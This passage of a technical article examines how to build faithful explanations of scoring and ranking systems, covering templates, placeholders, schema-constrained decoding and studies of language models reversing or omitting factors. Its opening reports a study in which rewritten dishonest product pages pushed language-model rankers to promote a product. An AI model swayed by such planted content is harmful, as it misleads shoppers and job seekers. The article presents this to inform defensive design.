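| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 85.8% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 73.2% |

The largest increase from a single kind of rewrite was 83.2 percentage points. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was also vulnerable, and its average rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

Asking for reasons with line citations made two of the three models worse. It helped Gemma resist the promoted product, but Gemma's overall ranking quality fell from 68.6 to 39.9 out of 100. In Gemma's original results, the kinds of rewrite whose misleading lines it cited most often also promoted products most (a correlation of 0.91 across the 22 kinds). Software that only checked whether each cited line existed would have accepted those citations. Making the model compare supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking worked better, but the promoted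 product still reached the top three far more often than with a truthful page.

These percentages show that one dishonest page can mislead a model even when it has truthful ones to compare it with. They don't measure how often shoppers encounter the problem, because Wen and colleagues gave the model a misleading page every time. Job matching has the same risk, since candidates write their own CVs and employers write their own advertisements. The sample record therefore identifies who wrote each source. If two sources disagree, the record should keep both.

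### Filters

Job A passed its *hard filters*, so they added nothing to its total. If the record left them out, a reader might think a strong skill match could make up for a missing degree.

For each job that a filter removes, the system needs a short entry that lists the filter, the value it read and the source of that value. The difference between "not found" and "absent" matters most here, because a failed filter removes a job, while a low factor score only moves it down. If the system can't find a required certificate, it should ask the job seeker before applying the filter.

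### When contributions don't add up

Job A's contributions add up to its lead of 0.16 over the average job. In many commercial scores, contributions don't add up this way. ComplyAdvantage, which sells software for screening people against sanctions lists and similar data, produces a match score that estimates the probability that an analyst would escalate a match. In an example from the company's *How the Search Algorithm Works*, an exact match on the common name "Muhammad Ali" scores 34. A matching country raises the score to 67, and a matching birth year then raises it to 95.

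The model is a logistic regression, which adds contributions on a scale called *log-odds* and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On that scale, the three scores are −0.66, 0.71 and 2.94. The country adds 1.37 and the birth year 2.24, even though the country adds more percentage points (33 versus 28).

Now suppose the client enters the birth year first. If the birth year adds the same 2.24, the log-odds rise from −0.66 to about 1.57, which is a probability of 83%. The birth year now adds 49 percentage points, and the country adds the remaining 12. Alone, the country would add 33 points and the birth year 49, for a sum of 82, but together they add only 61. The curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so the same contribution moves a high score less than one near 50%.

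A SHAP-style average over the two orders gives 22.5 points to the country and 38.5 to the birth year. These add up to 61, but neither describes what happened when the client entered the data in a particular order. For a logistic model, the record should store the contributions in log-odds, with the unit, the starting value and the final probability.

ComplyAdvantage gives its clients a simpler breakdown that sets the strongest factor to 5 and grades the others relative to it. In ComplyAdvantage's *Reading the Influencing Factors Breakdown in Seeker*, a search for Carol Ann Johnson returns Carl Johnson with a score of 28. Exact names get 5, inexact names 3, unmatched names −2 and name rarity 2. The 5 means only that the shared surname was the strongest factor in this match, so a match scoring 98 would also contain a 5.

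The rarity value is more likely to mislead. According to the documentation, both names are common and this lowers the score, but the value looks like a point in favour of the match. A language model given only the number could report it as support, a sign inversion caused by the record's design.

ComplyAdvantage's *Is the Match Score Fully Explainable?* describes the score as fully explainable because the company can trace every input and calculation. Clients can learn which factors mattered most, but they can't check the arithmetic because the company treats the exact weights and raw scores as intellectual property and doesn't share them. ComplyAdvantage's *Is the Match Score Deterministic?* confirms that the same search always gives the same score under the same configuration and model version, so clients can still test the system from outside, for example by removing the birth year and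 seeing how far the score falls.

NVIDIA's *Prediction Explainability* describes the object that its Kumo client returns, which contains the prediction, the full structured explanation and an optional summary written by a separate language model. If the summary fails, the structured explanation is still available, as it should be, because the record doesn't depend on the text that describes it. However, the summary field can hold either an explanation or a message about a connection problem, so a site that displays it unchecked could show a user an error message as the reason for her result. The text therefore needs its own status field.

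The attribution scores in Kumo's earlier guide, *Explainability*, run from 0 to 1 and have no sign, so they show the size of a value's influence but not its direction. The guide calls scores from 0.15 to 0.30 "strong", yet its sample summary describes a price with a score of 0.291 as contributing "moderately". NVIDIA's newer documentation advises against fixed labels like these unless someone has validated the thresholds.

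ComplyAdvantage's breakdown is quicker for an analyst to read, while Kumo's is more useful for tracing a prediction back to the data. Neither allows the simple check possible for job A, which is to add up six signed numbers.

### How much to disclose

The arguments against publishing exact weights concern gaming, trade secrets and privacy. In job A's search, a candidate who falsely claimed the fifth skill would raise her total by 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07, and published weights would show her how large that gain is. But hiding the weights gives little protection if nobody checks the claim. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the rewritten pages succeeded without any published weights. Giving more credit to skills that an issuer has confirmed would reduce the reward for lying, whether or not the candidate knows the formula.

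Gaming is a more serious concern in sanctions screening, where someone may look for the smallest name change that escapes detection. OpenSanctions (2022) still published the weights of its matching model, along with the training data, which came from 160,000 human decisions about merging entries. A provider can therefore operate this openly, though someone may have exploited the published information.

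A weighted sum is hard to keep as a trade secret. Anyone who sees job A's location figures can recover the weight by dividing the contribution by the difference between the score and the average: 0.09 / (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.15. Even without the contributions, five records with exact totals and sufficiently varied scores are enough to calculate all six weights if the weights add up to one. A company that wants to keep its weights secret has to blur the numbers, as ComplyAdvantage does, but then its clients can't verify them. For job matching, verification matters more than secrecy, since JobMatchAI lets users set the weights themselves and a company can publish a formula without publishing the software that reads the documents.

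Privacy is the best reason to limit disclosure, but it applies much more to the data in the record than to the weights. Kumo's optional summary sends the prediction and part of the related data to the language model the developer has configured, and NVIDIA warns that sensitive values may appear in the result. A designer can give each reader only the fields they need and store identifiers instead of copies of documents. Digital certificates can also help, because Sporny and colleagues' standard supports *selective disclosure*, which lets a person prove she holds a licence without revealing everything else on it.

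The comparison can also reveal other people's scores. If two applicants compete for a post and one sees that her experience score is 0.60 and the average is 0.50, she can work out that her rival scored 0.40. For small groups, the system should calculate contributions against a fixed reference, such as the average for a large set of past applicants, and name that reference in the record.

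## Writing the explanation from the record

Turning job A's record into two or three sentences means choosing which facts to mention, stating how each one affected the result, and wording the text. Methods differ in how many of these steps they leave to a language model, from none with a fixed template to up to all three with a plain prompt. Builders can combine methods, but none of them can correct errors in the record.

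### Fixed templates

A developer writes sentence patterns in advance, with a rule for when to use each one. For every record, software sorts the contributions, picks the patterns whose rules apply and copies in the values. One pattern might be "X raised this job's score the most", which applies when X has the largest positive contribution. For job A, this gives "Location raised this job's score the most".

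The same record always produces the same text, which can't contain a factor or number that is missing from the record. But a mistake in a rule affects every text produced with that rule. Suppose the software prints "X counted against this job" for every factor score below 0.50. The text would list Job A's company fit of 0.40 as a drawback, even though the average job also scores 0.40 and company fit therefore contributed nothing. The rule should have tested whether the contribution was negative.

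Templates can also read stiffly. Leng and colleagues used Microsoft's automatic rating tools to compare template texts for their restaurant recommender with a language model's texts. The model's texts scored 4.33 for coherence and 4.00 for fluency, while the templates scored 2.39 and 2.83. This quick check covered six scenarios and didn't measure accuracy, and better templates might have narrowed the gap. A job site with six factors could reasonably write good templates.

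*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a compromise for statistical reports. Software fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength, then prints the numerical content. The language model adds only short linking paragraphs. The paper compares this with a system in which the model reads the record and chooses the values for a template's slots. That system gives a weaker guarantee, because the model could put skill match in the slot for the largest factor even if another factor were larger, and the software would print it.

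### Placeholders

Another option is to let the model write the sentences but not the values. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Software gives the model the record.
2. The model writes ordinary text but puts a field name, such as `{{location.raw}}`, wherever a value belongs.
3. A parser replaces each field name with the value in the record.

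They also had GPT-4 write a normal text first and then convert it, which takes about twice as many tokens.

If the model writes a placeholder for location's contribution, it can't change 0.09 to 0.19, because it never writes the number itself. It can still name the wrong field, but this was rare when three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports. More than 99.5% were correct for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding references afterwards, by searching the finished text for values that match the data, gave the correct reference less than half the time. A search can't tell which field a number refers to when several fields have the same value. In Job A's record, for example, 0.50 is the average for experience, the score for salary and the average for salary.

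Text quality mostly held up for short biographies but fell somewhat for the basketball reports, which draw on many more fields. Depending on the model and task, up to 4% of texts contained a reference that the parser couldn't fill, so it printed "undefined" instead. In one setting, 2% of texts failed completely. A site that uses placeholders therefore needs a fallback template.

The model may also type a value directly instead of using a placeholder, and readers could easily trust that value as much as the others. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a protocol for verifying numbers in generated answers, warns that invented values can appear alongside credible references. A builder can reduce this risk by rejecting any text with a digit outside a placeholder, but the model still writes the words between the placeholders.

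### Forcing the output into a schema

A *schema* is a formal description of the permitted output, including its field names, data types and allowed values. *Schema-constrained decoding* enforces the schema while the model writes. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software tracks the current position in the schema and sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, so the model picks from the remaining tokens.

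Suppose a builder wants the model to cite a source for each sentence about job A and allows only the four identifiers in the record: CV-207, FORM-207, CERT-31 and JOB-A. The model is about to write CERT-32, which doesn't exist. After "CERT-3", the software rules out "2" because no allowed identifier continues that way. Only "1" is left, so the model writes CERT-31, which is a real certificate in SQL. If the sentence is about Python, that citation is wrong, and it is harder to catch than an invented one because a simple lookup will find CERT-31 in the record.

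The explanatory sentence goes in a free-text field, where the schema permits almost anything. The schema would accept "You are an expert in R" even though the software found no mention of R in the candidate's CV.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model. It also improved some of the content, because models that had written a price as text now wrote it as a number. But when one task called for both a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint. The schema allowed this because it required only one action. Another model requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

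The constraint adds little when a model already follows the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no change in correctness for the Llama and Mistral models it tested, whose output was always valid without the constraint. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid outputs rose by 15.5 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 5.5. In *STAGE* (2026), adding the constraint to a model already trained for the task lowered the accuracy of the model's values by two points.

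Even the format guarantee can fail if the decoding software doesn't support every rule in the schema. *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar, a widely studied decoding tool, accepted output that broke the schema's rules. Builders should also run an ordinary schema validator on the finished output.

Required fields can themselves cause errors. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of runs when it answered in prose, but in all 40 runs when the schema had a required field for sentiment. With an "insufficient evidence" option added, GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions, but nine open-weight models still did so in 60% to 100% of runs. In a further test, where decoding software enforced the schema, five open-weight models never used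 the option in the three fields that described the replies.

Usman designed these inputs to have no answer, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary systems fail. But a job-matching record can have the same problem. None of job A's factors has a negative contribution, so a required "main_weakness" field has no true answer. Offering the model "none" as an option may not help. The software can check whether any contribution is negative, and it should leave the field out of the record's schema if none is.

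### A prompt with only the selected facts

With this method, software selects the facts and a language model writes freely about them. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) includes a strict prompt that instructs the model to express every fact it receives, add and infer nothing, and preserve all numbers and dates exactly.

The only firm guarantee comes from limiting the input. A model that never receives the salary can't copy it from the record, but it can still make one up, because nothing forces it to follow the instructions.

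If the prompt contains only "location: same city" and "rank: 1", the model can't explain the ranking without inferring a connection between them, which a ban on inference forbids. The prompt should therefore state the connection as a fact, for example "Compared with the average job in this search, location raised the score more than any other factor".

The following invented texts show how three of the methods might describe job A. Words in bold are the language model's.

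| Method | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | Location raised this job's score the most: the job is in the same city as you. We found 4 of 5 skills that it requires. |
| Placeholders | **This job comes first mainly because it is in the** same city **as you. We also found** 4 of 5 skills **that it requires.** |
| Prompt | **This job tops your list because it is close to home and you have strong skills in SQL, Python, Tableau and statistics, despite it being a senior role.** |

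### "Mainly", "because" and "despite"

A program that checked only names and numbers would pass all three texts, because every skill and value in them appears in the record. But the text from the prompt is wrong or unsupported in several places. "Close to home" goes further than "same city", since a job across the city could be an hour away. The record also doesn't grade the candidate's skills, so it doesn't support "strong".

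"Despite it being a senior role" implies that experience counted against Job A, when it actually contributed +0.025. The contribution is positive because Job A scores 0.60 on this factor and the average job scores 0.50, so Job A fits the candidate's level better than the average job does. The phrase sounds reasonable because she is mid-level, but it inverts the sign of the contribution and contains no number for a program to check.

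"Tops your list because … you have strong skills" is also wrong, because skills add nothing to job A's lead over job B. The placeholder text names the right factor, location, but the record compares job A only with the average job, so the model had no evidence about which job ranks first. The template avoids this problem by claiming only that location raised the score.

Software can work out when such words are justified, provided the builder defines them first:

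| Wording | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| "mainly" | One factor accounts for more than half of the difference |
| "because" | The factor's contribution points towards the result, in the same comparison as the claim |
| "despite" | The factor's contribution points against the result |
| "slightly better" | The difference in totals is below a fixed limit, such as 0.02 |

Location accounts for 0.09 of job A's 0.16 lead over the average job, or 56%, so "mainly" is justified in that comparison. The software could also supply the whole phrase by replacing a placeholder, such as `{{location.effect}}`, with "raised the score more than any other factor". The model would then only order the facts and write the words that link them.

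### Planning and criticising: the multigraph attention system

Some systems have the language model plan an explanation before writing it, then judge several drafts. Leng, Liu and Ruiz built this into their recommender, which predicts how many stars a Yelp user would give a restaurant. The recommender uses one kind of network to link users who are friends and another to link restaurants that are close together, share customers or belong to the same category. Linked restaurants are called *neighbours*, even if they are far apart.

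For each neighbour of a restaurant, the model calculates a raw score from both restaurants' attributes, such as bike parking or a full bar:

raw score = (coefficients × the restaurant's attributes) + (coefficients × the neighbour's attributes)

The model then converts the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, if a restaurant has two neighbours with raw scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model uses these weights to average its internal descriptions of the neighbours, and further steps turn that average into a predicted rating.

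This gives the explanation two readable signals. The weights (*neighbour importance*) show which restaurants the model drew on most, and the coefficients (*feature relevance*) show which attributes gave those restaurants their weight.

Keeping both signals readable makes predictions less accurate. In Leng and colleagues' working paper, the fully readable version had a prediction error of 1.210 in Ontario, slightly worse than the best competing model's 1.203. A version whose feature relevance people can't read had an error of 1.130.

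The system writes an explanation as follows:

1. Software selects the most important neighbours among restaurants the user has rated highly. It then selects the attributes that did most to determine those neighbours' weights.
2. The language model receives only these restaurants and attributes, plus the recommended restaurant. It drafts several plans, each with a line listing the evidence it uses.
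3. Software rejects any plan whose evidence line contains a restaurant or attribute outside the selection.
4. The language model plays a fan of each neighbouring restaurant and scores the remaining plans for effectiveness, efficiency, persuasiveness, satisfaction, transparency and trust. The software averages the scores, giving more weight to more important neighbours.
5. The model writes several explanations from the best plan. The software filters and scores them in the same way, removes the evidence line and shows the winner.

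This takes 22 language model calls with three neighbours, three plans and three explanations, according to the formula in the appendix of *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multigraph Attention*. The appendix also describes a version that uses one call and a template version that uses none.

The evidence check is useful but narrow, because the software checks a list of evidence that the model itself writes. The model could list only permitted evidence and still mention something else in the explanation. The scoring step may catch this, since the model is instructed to give very low scores to texts with unsupported facts, but that relies on the model's judgement. Evaluative wording can also get through. One explanation in the study ended with the claim that a restaurant "perfectly matches your dining preferences", which neither signal can show.

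The software ranks attributes by the absolute size of their effects, which discards the signs. Suppose outdoor seating lowered two neighbours' raw scores by 0.6 each, while bike parking raised them by 0.4 each. Outdoor seating would rank first, and the prompt would list it as a relevant feature without indicating that it reduced the neighbours' importance. Even with its sign, the effect would explain a neighbour's importance but not why the predicted rating was high.

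The text also leaves out the network of friends, which the recommender uses, because the explanation prompt contains only information about restaurants. If friends' tastes had driven a recommendation, the text might still attribute it to chicken wings.

Leng and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4o on a set of 102 Ontario restaurants. They were mainly concerned with *contextual misattribution*, in which the model gives one restaurant's attributes to another. With ordinary prompts, three annotators found an unsupported or contradictory statement in 24.24% of explanations. The full procedure reduced this to 9.8%, but it changed several things at once, so the test doesn't show whether the planning helped or whether a shorter list of facts would have been enough. The annotators also compared the texts with the facts in the prompt, which didn't include the direction of each attribute's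 effect, so a text that reversed an effect could pass.

Readers in a separate experiment rated these explanations higher for trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction than explanations from SHAP values, but not clearly higher for transparency. The scoring step may have contributed to this, because Leng and colleagues weighted the six criteria by how well each predicted readers' engagement in a pilot study. In the pooled pilot results for future interest, trust had a coefficient of 0.282 and transparency −0.010. Weights like these favour drafts that make people want more recommendations, and none of the six criteria measures agreement with the recommender's numbers. A builder who wants accurate explanations should reject drafts that disagree with the record before choosing the most readable one.

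### FIRE

Sani and colleagues use a simpler design for hotels, films and restaurants. A language model extracts users' needs and items' features from reviews, and software groups similar phrases under names such as "attentive concierge". A tree-based model then predicts whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative, and SHAP estimates how much each need or feature contributed to the prediction. A language model receives the predicted opinion and the names of up to five of the most influential needs and features, then writes an explanation of at most 20 to 30 words.

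FIRE also selects features by the absolute size of their scores and omits the signs. If poor room service lowered a positive prediction, the language model's prompt includes only the feature's name, the word "positive" and an instruction to be enthusiastic, with no indication of whether room service helped or hurt.

The prompt also requires a link between a user's need and an item's feature, but SHAP gives each a separate contribution and doesn't show that one satisfied the other, so the language model has to supply the link. Sani and colleagues report one failure in which the text presents an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms as meeting the user's expectations for convenient dining. In other cases, all the influential factors were needs or all were features, so the explanation lacked one half of the link. A template could omit the link in these cases.

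Sani and colleagues measured alignment by checking whether an explanation mentioned the same need and feature as the user's review. On the hotel data, FIRE matched the need in 56% of cases and the feature in 24%, compared with 46% and 22% for the best alternative. This shows that its texts are more relevant to what guests wrote about, but not that they match the SHAP values, because the explanations were compared with the reviews.

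### Choosing which factors to mention

Both systems select what to report before the language model writes anything, so the text's coverage depends on that selection. The simplest rule is to report a fixed number of factors, but this covers some cases much better than others. Two factors, location and skills, make up 78% of job A's lead over the average job, while the top four factors in Pratama and Tseng's credit model carried only 72.3% of the attribution on average.

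A better rule is to add factors to the text from largest to smallest, ignoring signs, until they cover a set share of the total, such as 75%, or until there are four. If four factors don't reach that share, the text should mention that smaller factors also counted.

That rule can still leave out the main drawback. In the earlier hospital example, the contributions were +0.12 for skills, +0.09 for experience and −0.06 for location. Skills and experience make up 78% of the total, so the software would stop there and not mention that the post is on site. To prevent this, it can include the strongest opposing factor if it makes up at least, say, 10% of the total. Location makes up 22%, so the explanation would mention it.

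A site that earns money from applications may prefer to leave drawbacks out, but the job seeker needs them to decide whether to apply. The minimum size for an opposing factor matters too, because a "but" followed by a trivial factor makes a clear result look balanced. In a credit refusal, the opposing factors favour the applicant. The lender can mention one, but it shouldn't replace a principal reason for the refusal.

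Some facts are worth mentioning even though they contributed nothing. Salary's contribution for Job A is zero only because the average job scores equally badly on salary. The text can add "The middle of the pay range is 42,000; you asked for 50,000" as separate information, without presenting it as a reason for the ranking.

An explanation is hardest to write when the largest factors all count against the result. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 25%, and the average risk is 20%. One applicant's three largest factors each lower her risk by 3 percentage points, but ten smaller ones each raise it by 2 points. Her risk is 20 − 9 + 20 = 31%, so the lender refuses her. If the software selected the top three factors by size, the language model would have to explain a refusal from three reasons to approve the loan. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that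 models invent reasons in this situation. The software should first keep only the factors that raised her risk, then rank those by size. The text should also explain that many small factors together led to the refusal.

Filtering by direction doesn't help if no factor supports the result. This can happen when a job site compares each job with last year's average instead of the current search. In a search with only 12 jobs, the best one might total 0.48 against an average of 0.56, with location contributing −0.045, skills −0.035 and the other factors nothing. It ranks first only because the other 11 jobs score lower. The software can detect this from the signs of the contributions and show a fixed text without calling the language model: "This job has the highest score of the 12 in your search, but it scores below last year's average, mainly because of its location."

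## How constrained explanations still misreport the scores

Language models that write from a record rarely invent facts. In the available tests, they more often left out an important factor, reversed a factor's direction or put the factors in the wrong order. Readers can easily miss these errors because every name and number in the text may be correct.

### Texts learned from reviews

Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six systems that imitate customer reviews and have no record to work from. The tests covered five categories of Amazon products. A language model first split each customer's review into short statements. From a sweater review, for example, it took the statements that the design was cute and the material felt cheap. Each system then wrote an explanation for the same customer and product without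 seeing the review, and another language model compared the explanation with the statements.

The systems scored high on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, averaging between 0.81 and 0.90, where the maximum is 1. But the reviews supported only 4.38% to 32.88% of the statements in the generated texts, depending on the system and the product category. Even in the best case, the texts covered less than 30% of what the customers had written.

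Different systems did best on the two measures. XRec, the only one of the six that Kabongo and Guigue classify as based on a large language model, had some of the lowest similarity scores but the best-supported statements in four of the five categories.

The percentages are low partly because the test was hard, since a statement can be true of a phone even if this customer never mentioned it. XRec also ran on a language model from 2023. The test measured agreement with a review, not with factor scores, so the gap between these figures and those of a constrained system doesn't measure how much constraints help. The results are still a good reason to distrust similarity as evidence of accuracy.

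### Omission

Vyas and colleagues audited 95 of JobMatchAI's explanations and found no unsupported claim in any of them.

That is a good result, but 95 texts is a small sample. If 3% of all JobMatchAI's explanations contained an unsupported claim, a random sample of 95 would still contain none about one time in 18. The 95 texts also came from only 16 user profiles, and texts about the same person are likely to share faults. In the extreme case, where each person's texts are either all sound or all faulty, the audit amounts to 16 independent tests. Finding no unsupported claims would then be compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

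The same texts named the most important factor in only 67 of 95 cases (70.5%). The rate was 93.8% for strong matches but 58% to 59% for medium and weak ones, where the model wrote mostly about what was wrong with the match. Vyas and colleagues searched for keywords, so they may have missed texts that referred to a factor indirectly, for instance by praising someone's "background in Python" without using the word "skill".

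Some of these omissions may also be reasonable. In the earlier search, the average job scores 0.70 for skills and 0.40 for location. Suppose another job scores 0.65 for skills and 0 for location, and equals the average on everything else. Skills have the largest weighted score (0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23), so an audit based on weighted scores would flag a text that leaves them out. But location pulls the job 0.06 below the average and skills only 0.02, so a text that explains the weak match by location alone gives the right reason.

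Another of the audit's criteria was too lenient. It required each text to present any factor that scored below 0.5 as a weakness, and 86 of the 91 texts with such a factor passed. But a low score isn't always a drawback, as job A's company fit showed, so a text could misreport the record and still pass.

Omission is probably the easiest of these errors to reduce, because a builder can tell the model which factors to include. Van den Bulck and colleagues instructed five language models to explain how each of the three leading factors had contributed, and the models mentioned between 94.3% and 99.9% of them. *NEURON* (2026) describes a system for explaining clinical predictions whose texts covered 94.2% of the total attribution. But a text that mentions every important factor can still describe some of them wrongly.

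### A loan explained backwards

Pratama and Tseng publish one explanation from their credit system in full. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predictive model estimated a 94% risk of default. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters was then prompted to explain this estimate in two or three sentences. The prompt listed the four strongest factors, each with a signed number and a note on whether it increased or decreased the risk.

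| Factor | Recorded effect on the risk | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised it (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Venture purpose | Lowered it (−0.072) | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it (−0.057) | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it (−0.009) | Raised it |

The text said that the applicant's "age, income, and home ownership status" increased the risk, as did the venture purpose. It got the direction of one factor right and three wrong. It also left out the loan amount, which had almost three times the effect of the next largest factor. A loan officer who relied on this text might advise the applicant to drop the venture, although the record points to asking for a smaller loan.

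Age was not one of the four factors, but the language model could have taken it from the applicant's profile, which was in the same prompt. Removing the profile might have kept age out of the text, but it would not have stopped the model from reversing the direction that the prompt gave for a factor.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that what the language model had learned about lending in general outweighed the numbers. This fits the venture purpose, since new businesses are risky, but it doesn't fit income. Most people would expect an income of $92,000 to lower the risk, and in the record it did. A simpler explanation, which covers all three reversals, is that the prompt labelled the risk "HIGH" and the model presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for that label. The credit model's unstable attributions are a separate problem, because the text contradicted the signs in the prompt whether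 or not those signs were right.

The software was set to always choose the most probable next token, so it would normally produce the same wrong text each time for this applicant. One case with a small model from 2023 is enough to show that signed inputs don't guarantee correct directions, but not to estimate how often the directions are wrong.

### Error rates in five models

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often constrained explanations misreport the scores. They used data on German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law school applicants, and from each set took 100 people whom a predictive model had rated unfavourably. In October 2026, five language models explained every result in at most 250 words. The prompt gave the three leading factors, their SHAP values and the meaning of a positive or negative sign.

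| Model | Leading factors mentioned | Values correct | Directions correct | Positions in the order correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 99.6% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 94.3% | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 97.0% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied values fairly well, including the two small ones at the bottom of the table. They differed much more in how accurately they reported direction. To copy "48 months", a model only has to find the number, but to report a direction it has to write a sentence about why something helped or hurt and keep the direction correct.

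These percentages count factors rather than texts, and a text is wrong if any one of its factors is wrong. With three factors per text, the best model's 1.4% of reversed directions could affect up to about 4% of its explanations. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* shows how quickly small rates add up. In 100 texts with four factors each, a DeepSeek model gave the right direction for 95.8% of factors, the right value for 99.0% and the right position for 90.0%. Even so, 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. (The researchers had deliberately kept the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement.)

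In 86% of the sign inversions in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, the text presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models did this to between 51% and 59% of all favourable factors, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6. Because most of the errors run in the same direction, they don't cancel out over many texts. They make refusals look better founded than they were and lead people to try to fix things that already count in their favour. The study included only unfavourable decisions, so it can't show whether texts about approvals tend to make the opposite error.

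### Expectation overrides the evidence

Van den Bulck and colleagues traced many of the errors to two mechanisms. In one, a language model's explanation follows the model's own expectation instead of the record. This led gpt-4o-mini to reverse the favourable effect of one to five years' experience in 37 of 39 cases among the Saudi employees. Its stated reasoning was that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which is sensible in general but wrong about this predictive model.

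The error was more common in texts for women than in texts for men, because 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. gpt-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important factor in 37% of texts for women and 70% of texts for men. The gap between younger and older employees was similar, and relabelling the younger ones as older hardly changed the accuracy of their texts (34% before, 32% after). The model made the same mistake about anyone with a short career, so hiding age would not have helped while career length was still in the input.

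Three more factors in the German loan data sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a "critical" credit history. They account for 43% of the sign errors in that data set, and gpt-4o-mini never described them correctly. The record's wording may have contributed to the errors, since the full label for the credit history is "critical/other credits" and more than 40% of approved borrowers have it.

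In these examples, errors and surprising factors go together, but the factors could be hard to describe for a reason other than being surprising. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) came closer to isolating the cause. They had four language models describe 60 tables of SHAP values about football matches, loans and students. Then they reversed every sign and the order of importance, left the factors' values unchanged, and had the models describe the tables again. A football table might now show that scoring many goals had reduced a team's chance of winning an award.

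With the original tables, the models gave the wrong direction for at most 4% of factors. With the altered tables, they gave the original, sensible direction instead of the altered one for 15% to 31% of factors, without any instruction to do so. They still copied about 98% of the values correctly, so they were still reading the table. In the student data, they most often restored the direction of past failures, which is probably the hardest factor to present as an advantage.

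The experiment shows that a model with 98% accuracy on ordinary tables can do much worse on strange ones. It doesn't predict an error rate for a working system, because the altered tables were deliberately absurd and real records will contain far fewer surprises.

The text is supposed to report what the predictive model did, even where a reader might welcome a correction because the model probably has a fault, as when it rewards past failures. Suppose a lender's model rewards a "critical" credit history because of a quirk in old data. An accurate explanation would let an applicant or auditor notice the quirk. If the text gave a more sensible reason instead, it would hide the quirk while the lender kept using the model.

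### Inventing a reason for the outcome

In the other mechanism, the language model invents a reason because nothing in the prompt supports the decision. This was the case for a third of the students, whose three leading factors all pointed towards passing. Both ministral-14b and mistral-large-2512 described favourable factors as risks.

The study's design probably made this situation more common than usual. Van den Bulck and colleagues assigned a student to remedial classes if the predicted risk of failing was 10% or more. With such a low threshold, a student's main factors can all reduce the risk and still leave it at 12%. An accurate text would describe the risk as low but above the threshold. A lender that refuses applicants at a low predicted risk would face the same problem.

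Students in poor health were in this situation more often than the others (44% compared with 25%). Even when the prompts did not mention health, mistral-large-2512 gave the right direction for 83% of factors in the texts of students in poor health and 92% in the others'. For ministral-14b, the figures were 56% and 75%.

gpt-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts instead of the direction. It told Saudi employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. The model had swapped the employee's value for the most common value among employees with a favourable result, then built a reason on it. It did this in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included age, gender and health, and in 20 of 38 when the prompt left them out. Removing sensitive data from a prompt is usually a sensible precaution,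 but here it made a small model less accurate.

Stating each factor's direction in words can help when a model misreports a factor because it is surprising. If the model misreports because it has no reason to give, selecting factors by direction or using a fixed text can help.

### Order and emphasis

Even claude-sonnet-4-6 put only 92.4% of the leading factors in the right position. In most such errors in the study, the text named the right three factors but swapped two of them. Each swap misplaces two factors, so a 7.6% error rate corresponds to a swap in about one text in nine. On the German loan data, where the model scored 84.0%, it would be nearly one in four.

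Some of these swaps mislead nobody, such as one between factors with SHAP values of 0.051 and 0.050, but the measure counts them the same as a swap between factors with values of 0.30 and 0.05. Even larger swaps may matter little in a refusal notice that lists several principal reasons. The order matters more when the text advises someone what to do next, as the texts in this study had to. An applicant who is told that her account balance was the main problem may work on that and leave the length of the loan unchanged.

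A model may also order the factors by its prior assumptions about a subject instead of by their scores. In the German data, gpt-4o-mini put the checking account first whatever its actual rank. The checking account was the leading factor for 57% of men and 38% of women, so the model named the right leading factor more often for men (90%) than for women (65%).

A single phrase can misstate a factor's importance even when the factors appear in the right order. One text in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* introduced a student's past failures, the fourth and least important factor, with the words "most critically". Only two of 100 texts had this kind of error, but a check of factor order would miss it.

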